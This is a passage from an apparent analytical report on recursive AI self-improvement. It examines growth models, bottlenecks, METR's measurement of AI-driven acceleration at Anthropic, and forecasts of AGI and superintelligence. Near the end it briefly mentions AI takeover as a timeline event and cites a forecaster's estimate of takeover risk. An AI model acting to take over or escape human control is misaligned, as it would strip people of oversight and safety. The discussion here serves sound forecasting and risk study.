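This makes doubling times misleading. Suppose a lab releases a new system every six months, and the first release doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16. The average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to six weeks. Someone who extended that trend would predict infinite efficiency on a nearby date, although the generation time is still six months. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier labs to report their generation times.

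AI's growth rate can keep rising without AI approaching an asymptote, a date at which its level would become infinite. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times better after a year, but its level would never become infinite. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether an asymptote is coming without strong assumptions about what happens later, because slow progress at one stage can give way to much faster progress at another.

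Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin with AI progressing exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and growth would become faster than exponential. Once generation times stopped falling, progress would be exponential again but at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as improvements ran out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes that when research becomes fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration, and that increasing difficulty can later end it.

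### More labor or more intelligence

These models describe efficiency, so doubling *A* produces more AI researchers but doesn't make them more capable. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion, and considers the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion an important gap in the research.

Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Most people who have worked on a hard research problem would doubt this, and the same doubt applies to millions of copies of a mediocre AI researcher. Tadepalli's model partly avoids the problem by separating which tasks AI can do from how much of each it can do, but within a task, quantity still makes up for quality.

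Ord sees the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research time to make its successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if the model is right about efficiency, but the model also assumes that every gain in AI makes it a better AI researcher. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, points out that a system can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. If so, part of each gain doesn't contribute to the next, and the feedback loop is weaker than the equation implies.

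A lab that needs less computing power for a given result can use what it saves to train a better model. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 16-point gap between the two Claude models would then correspond to between three and four doublings. This conversion assumes that better software helps as much as more chips would, and that the index measures the abilities that matter. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and could improve much more slowly elsewhere.

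The choice of measure can even produce a singularity when nothing extraordinary happens. Ord's example is the time a system can work before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if its reliability on some set of tasks reaches 100%. Such a system might still learn slowly, lack originality and fail at other work. METR's time horizons are roughly this kind of measure, so a forecast that they will reach infinity by some year is not a forecast of superintelligence.

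## Check what could slow the process, and what has been measured

The growth equation assumes that more research labor always means faster progress. AI research also needs chips for experiments, months of training time, good data and judgment about which ideas to pursue, and a shortage of any of these could slow the feedback loop. Until 2026, people debated the size of this effect with little data. Frontier labs have since published figures on how much research AI does and how quickly their models are improving, but some of the figures conflict, and Anthropic has not published its most informative ones.

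### Work that stays at human speed

The simplest limit is any part of research that AI can't do. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the rest takes as long as before, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share becomes 100 times faster | Overall speed if that share takes no time at all |
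|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 1,000 times |

If 90% of the work is automated, research can become at most ten times as fast, even with infinitely fast AI. Automating another 9% of the work helps far more than making the AI faster, because it raises the overall speed from about 9 times to about 50 times. Most of the gain comes when the last human tasks are automated, so a small speed-up today is weak evidence against a large one later. However, those last tasks may also be the hardest to automate.

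The formula underestimates the speedup if researchers can change how they work. When coding takes less time, they can run experiments they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tested this with a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every project still needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double their output, by spending all their time on the other work, and would need only twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so the proportions can't be fixed unless much of the new code is useless.

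In the standard economic model that Kwa used, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The exponent is the share of the researcher's time that coding used to take. The result hardly changes with how well code can replace other kinds of work.

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed-up that would explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
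|---|---|---|---|
| Badly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a bad replacement, people would write this much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their time for other things. If it is a good replacement, a smaller speed-up is enough, because people shift their time toward coding.

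But counting lines of code may exaggerate the gain. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the modeling.

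Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as a lab applies more computing power and AI agents to a problem, a larger share of the effort will be duplicated. It also cites the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The growth equation already includes both effects, with λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, so they are reasons to choose less favorable values rather than separate objections. OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem suggests that duplication can be manageable when a computer can check the answer.

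### Computing power and training time

Researchers interviewed in 2025 raised computing power more often than any other technical limit. People can't tell whether an idea in machine learning works without running it, and that occupies chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety:

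software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With a fixed supply of chips, ten times as much labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast. On this formula, scarce chips weaken the feedback loop but don't stop it. If thought could not replace experiments at all, the speed of progress would have a ceiling, as it does when some of the work stays at human speed.

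The usual reply is that researchers with more time can get more out of each experiment by finding errors before a run starts, testing ideas on small models and stopping hopeless runs early. This works only if results on small models predict results on large ones. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. A small test could miss such a change, in which case even a million AI researchers would still have to wait for time on the largest computers.

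So far the labs have avoided the shortage by getting more chips. Kwa estimates that computing power is growing threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula would be enough to multiply total research input by about 1.6 each year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which is possible because other users still have most of the chips. Within a few years the top labs may hold so large a share that their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster production would require dramatic economic changes. A chip shortage could therefore end an acceleration that had already begun.

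Training takes time as well as chips. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. If each model has to finish training before it can help with the next, a lab can complete three or four generations a year. Ord's result on generation times then rules out infinite growth, but not an explosion in the looser sense. For example, if a lab completed three generations a year and each brought as much progress as a year used to, it would progress three times as fast as before.

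Labs also don't need a new large training run for every improvement, because later stages of training can produce gains between those runs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. The two predicted text about equally well after their first stage of training, yet GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

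### Data and judgment

A shortage of training data could slow AI progress no matter how many AI researchers there were. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answers this objection in the episode *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter existing text and generate artificial text, which is ordinary machine-learning work that AI could take over.

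The study used public datasets, so it is a less reliable guide to what labs do privately. It also concerns text, which is abundant. Patel admits that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. There are few records of what a good editor does and why, and filtering existing text won't produce them.

Cindy Wu, another of Patel's critics, argued that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. Before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that reflects the real goal and can't be raised by cheating. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text withheld from its training, or how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. He added that methods developed for a narrow problem often work widely. Researchers designed the transformer, the basis of today's language models, for translation.

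This reply only partly answers Wu's objection. The ability to predict text is easy to measure, but GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at it despite being far apart in capability. Patel also suggests testing whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity, but this test would provide almost no guidance until a system was close to succeeding. Liu and colleagues regard unreliable feedback as one of the two main obstacles to self-improvement, because errors in judging one generation can accumulate in later ones.

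METR tested AI's research judgment directly in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning helps less with such work because success is hard to define or slow to appear, as when a lab chooses a new research direction.

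Quantity can make up for some of this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues now test many more ideas with AI's help, including some they would once have dropped to save a day or two of programming. A lab that can test a hundred ideas with little effort doesn't need to know in advance which one is good. But it can't test that many in full-scale training runs, so somebody still has to choose what goes into those.

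### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) combines many of these limits in one estimate in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress compared with nearly any other technology, but he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns diminish sharply, and that labs need exponentially growing resources to keep up their present pace, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

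On a scale where 1 is enough for the loop to sustain itself, Naam puts today's loop at between 0.1 and 0.2. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which gives a strength of a little under 0.6 by the condition that Cunningham and colleagues proposed. A 1.5-fold gain would give about 0.16, within Naam's range. The two measures may not measure exactly the same thing, but much of the disagreement seems to be about how much AI has actually raised researchers' productivity.

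Naam's estimate uses data from a period when people still did most of the work. Under the partial-automation formula, the loop could become much stronger as the last human tasks disappear, so a weak loop in 2026 doesn't guarantee a weak one later. The white paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is more optimistic about returns, arguing from preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Naam says he could be wrong and that everyone needs better data. He also argues that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating, and the most important measurements of this came out after he wrote his essay.

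### How much of the research AI does

The prediction that AI will take over AI research has the most direct evidence. METR measures the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

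These are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check, so time horizons are better evidence of whether AI can carry out research than of whether it can decide what to research. Regular doubling in time horizons also doesn't show by itself that AI is speeding up its own development, because steady human effort could produce the same exponential growth.

In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If that 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, although AI also assists with much of the remaining work. The rise is more striking than the level, but two measurements can't show how the share will grow, and a lab naturally hands over the easiest work first.

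The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training models, although researchers described "signs of life" there. So the 26% probably includes little of the most important work.

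Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. The 12% of code changes that needed no human help can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because the two labs counted different things.

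A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) quoted the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This seems to contradict the earlier statement, but both can be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could do a lot of useful work and still only keep progress at its old pace, as Naam suspects. Kavukcuoglu's remark would then support the claim that AI has taken on some of the research, but not that progress has become faster.

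### Whether progress has become faster

The best evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

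AP (2026) reported METR's central estimate, that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out its limits. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Other defensible ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The METR team was not unanimous. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

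Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company argued that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's published estimate was lower than METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said a figure above that was plausible.

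Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. This evidence is relevant to whether chips, data and judgment will limit progress, and it comes from people with inside access to a lab, but outsiders can't tell how good it is.

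Progress across the industry looks less dramatic. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The two releases were 67 days apart, and the usual trend would have added between two and three points in that time. One record can't establish a new trend, though, because labs release their best models at irregular intervals.

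The last clear change in the index's slope came in 2024, when labs introduced models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three measures, but no acceleration on a fourth. AI was not yet good enough to do much research in 2024, so the pace can evidently double for reasons other than AI doing the research.

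The sharpest acceleration is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

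A seven times faster fall in loss does not mean that AI is progressing seven times faster. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though its models improved enormously. Comparing the later fall with this slow period therefore makes it look more exceptional than a fuller measure of progress would. Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

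Broader indexes show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR staff offered a hypothesis for this on December 5. They suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from longer output, so a better base model need not bring an equal rise in final scores.

The fall itself may also have an unexciting explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect all at once, and the company could apply a large stock of computing power that it had not been using for pretraining. On this account, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. If AI is finding the improvements instead, the fast decline could continue.

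### What caused Anthropic's speed-up

Faster progress supports a singularity prediction only if AI is causing the speedup. Under its safety policy, Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI's work plausibly explains the increase better than growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks progress at Anthropic already meets this definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already reached its early-warning threshold.

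METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, but this was a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased training compute faster than before. It thought other factors probably played a large role at the start of the acceleration, in late 2025.

One way to check the 80% is to calculate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. If the computing power used for training grows at its old rate, all the acceleration must come from better software. *My picture of the present in AI* puts software's share of past progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. At 60%, software progress must become (2 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 2.7 times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't grow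 any faster, labor must rise by the square of that, about sevenfold. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to around ten for today's researchers because they have already used some of the easier ideas.

Estimates based on researchers' productivity are lower. By the same steps, Kwa's figure of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 would make overall progress about 1.35 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast would speed up progress by 15% to 20%. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that progress would be 1.75 times as fast if employees did everything four times as fast. Better models and help with tasks other than coding could explain part of the gap between these figures and METR's, but so could causes other than AI.

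In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That fits Cotra's figure well, but such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

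Several other inputs were also growing:

- **Experiments.** Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. As a rough check, if labor and research computing power both rose by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponents would credit 55% of the effect to labor. Multiplying METR's 80% by 0.55 gives 44%.
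- **Training methods.** In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each lab sped up once, by a similar amount. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.
- **Staff and money.** One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. Revenue pays for both researchers and chips.

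Tadepalli's point has different implications for two kinds of prediction. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI did cause that growth indirectly. A prediction based on the slower economic loop can count this growth, but a prediction of an explosion through software alone can't, because such an explosion has to work with a roughly fixed supply of chips.

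METR's evidence that the change has lasted also doesn't settle whether AI researchers caused it. Newer unreleased models stayed on the faster trend, which makes a one-time jump less likely. But OpenAI's faster trend after 2024 also lasted, and AI researchers did not cause it.

### Observations that would tell the causes apart

| What to check | If AI is causing the acceleration | If something else is |
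|---|---|---|
| Research chips, staff and spending | They grow at their old rates while progress gets faster | They start growing faster before progress does |
| The trend at a single lab | It keeps getting steeper as AI takes over more of the work | It steepens once and then stays straight |
| Labs with similar resources | Those that have automated more research speed up more | Those that adopt the same training method speed up by similar amounts |
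| Projects that go without the newest AI | They fall well behind | They nearly keep up |
| The origin of each major improvement | AI proposed it, or ran tests that people had no time for | People had the idea earlier, or it came from a larger training run |

So far, outsiders can attempt only the comparison between labs. Anthropic reports more automation than Google DeepMind and seems to have sped up more, as the AI explanation predicts. *My picture of the present in AI* also expects a smaller speed-up at Google DeepMind, because it judges the lab's models substantially worse at coding and research. But the two companies differ in many other ways, and some Google DeepMind staff may be using Anthropic's models.

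Withholding AI from randomly chosen projects would be the most convincing test. METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial with newer models, but by then too many developers were unwilling to work without AI. A lab could still run such a test by withholding only its newest internal model for a few weeks and comparing how much the projects with and without it achieved.

Most of the other checks need records that only the labs have. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments require frontier companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. Companies can withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic agreed to let METR check how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, then dropped the check midway through the assessment.

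## Work a singularity forecast through from start to finish

Many published dates for "the singularity" are dates for some other event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they discuss AI timelines: an AI system gains a particular ability, AI changes the physical world, human decisions stop mattering, people drop out of AI research, AI visibly takes over, or everyone dies. Years could separate these events, so it helps to ask which event a forecast dates, and then which steps toward that event the forecaster has evidence for.

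### Forecasts that date AGI

In the fall of 2026, two founders of Google DeepMind gave forecasts for AGI. Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sets.

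Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029 counting from October 2026. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He would test for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity.

In June, Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, or mid-2029 to mid-2031, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. His October window starts about eight months earlier and ends about 20 months earlier. Other outlets quote different figures for his earlier forecast, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The report attributes the shift partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. But the progress it describes is mostly a large funding round, better predictions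 of how drugs bind to proteins, and plans for a first human trial, none of which has much to do with general intelligence.

On December 3 Hassabis told an audience at MIT that humanity had reached the foothills of the singularity and that AGI might be only a few years away. *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the talk, puts both remarks in its headline, which can make the few years seem to apply to the singularity too, but Hassabis gave a time only for AGI. He also said that current systems still make mistakes on basic questions and can't propose an original conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis.

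Hassabis expects change with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which would fit a century of change into a decade. His baseline is the Industrial Revolution, though, so his figure for speed can't be compared with the tenfold speed-up over today's pace that AI Impacts asked researchers about.

### Kurzweil's 2045

Since 2005, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The 16-year gap shows that he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion within months of AGI. He uses "singularity" to mean the merging of human brains with AI, which depends on connecting brains to computers. That is a separate question from whether AI can do AI research. His 2045 date therefore doesn't support a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2028, and a reader could accept it while rejecting the whole argument about self-improvement.

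### AI 2027 and its successors

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can come before its median. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 8%. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would fall in 2030, when the total passes 50%.

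The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then moved back and forth. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

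The team had been using METR's time horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive, but nobody could say how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any horizon would be. So in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers. The forecast dates came out only slightly earlier.

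The large change came in November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now every member thinks it will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The post's title says an intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027, but the 35% estimate means at least one member thinks AI of that level probably won't exist before 2028.

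Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. If something this unlikely seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement was wrong. Lifland and colleagues mainly look for faults in the model, in an analysis they call highly preliminary. METR's own range was wide, so there is reason to doubt the measurement too.

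The team also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolating the share of research that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Neither calculation includes feedback. A toy model by Tom Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away, but it assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI research speeds itself up on a fixed supply of chips, so its result is useful only to readers who accept that assumption. Most of the methods also use figures from Anthropic or from METR's study of it, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it seems.

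### Patel's 2030 and Christiano's one in three

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He attributes the change to AI's results in mathematics, evidence that AI was already speeding up the labs' work, and three months of arguing about the subject.

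Patel's case rests mostly on AI taking over AI research, which he thinks could happen within a couple of years or even a couple of months. He argues that AI research benefits from two things AI already does well in mathematics, trying many well-defined possibilities and combining ideas from neighboring fields. He cites an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that labs care more about whether a method works than about theory.

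Patel gives less evidence for what happens next. In his later answers to critics, he imagines AI researchers compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, roughly six years of work, into one year. He doesn't derive that rate from a growth model. He also uses "superintelligence" in a weaker sense than most of the literature does, requiring only that AI be at least as good as the best expert in every field.

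Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave one of the earliest dates. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year of November 2026 if nobody slows development. By superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything. In Patel's 2023 episode, also titled *Paul Christiano*, he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The two forecasts may not describe exactly the same level of ability, but that difference can't explain such a large change.

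Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI development, which he says would rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of labor going into AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz counts Christiano's forecast among the reactions to METR's report.

The news article *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) leads with a different number, Christiano's estimate of the chance that AI takes over. That estimate allows for developers slowing down, while the one-in-three estimate assumes they don't. If they went ahead at full speed, he would put the takeover risk significantly above 10%. Because the two published numbers rest on different conditions, comparing them directly doesn't show that he thinks superintelligence would be safe two times in three.

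### Erdil's long view

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long expected AGI to take decades. His median date for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode in which he and Kokotajlo compare forecasts. He nevertheless expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

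Erdil doubts that there will be a software-only singularity that fits something like ten years of progress into six months. He considers the evidence too weak for high confidence and puts the chance at perhaps 10% to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. (Patel's written summary gives Erdil's figure as around 20% "before 2029", which uses the top of the range and a deadline almost a year earlier.) Erdil says this is his main difference with both Kokotajlo and Christiano.

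### Multiplying the survey answers

A reader who would rather not rely on any one forecaster might try to build a forecast from surveys. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance by 2039. The median AI Impacts respondent gave the argument for explosive feedback an even chance of being correct. Multiplying gives

0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.10

or a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and an intelligence explosion follows. The multiplication is correct, but almost everything that goes into it is open to question.

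The first two numbers are medians, and a product of medians need not match what the typical expert believes. Suppose a panel had three members:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | If so, chance by 2039 | Chance of AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Second expert | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Third expert | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 10% |

The medians in the first two columns match LEAP's and multiply to 20%. The median expert's own estimate for 2039 is half that.

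The even chance is an odder number to multiply by, because respondents were rating an argument, not forecasting an explosion. Replacing it with the same survey's 20% for a dramatic speed-up within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives 4%. Using the 80% for a speed-up within 30 years gives 16%, but the speed-up could then come as late as 2069.

The two surveys also had different respondents and covered different kinds of AI. LEAP's definition allows AI to fall short on a tenth of the desk tasks in each job, while AI Impacts' argument begins with AI doing nearly all research and development. LEAP's panel could therefore correctly declare that AGI exists before AI reaches that point.

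Then there is correlation. Multiplying 20% by 50% assumes that the feedback argument is no more likely to hold in a world where AGI comes early. But both may depend on how easy AI research is to automate. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is easy. In that case, AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by 2039 and strong feedback has an 80% chance. If automation is hard, the chances are 5% and 40%. Averaged over both cases, this gives 20% for AGI and 50% for feedback, just as in the surveys. The chance of getting both is

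0.25 × 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.145

which is almost half as much again as 10%. Correlation could also lower the answer, for instance if an early AGI alarmed governments into restricting research. With nothing to go on but the 20% and the 50%, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 20%.

The most serious problem is that the multiplication treats AGI as the cause of the explosion. Patel and the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over AI research first and to reach AGI as a result. If they are right, an explosion would be one of the main ways for AGI to arrive by 2039. The chance of an explosion given AGI by 2039 would then be much higher than any estimate of the chance that AGI would cause one afterwards.

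### A believer's and a skeptic's numbers

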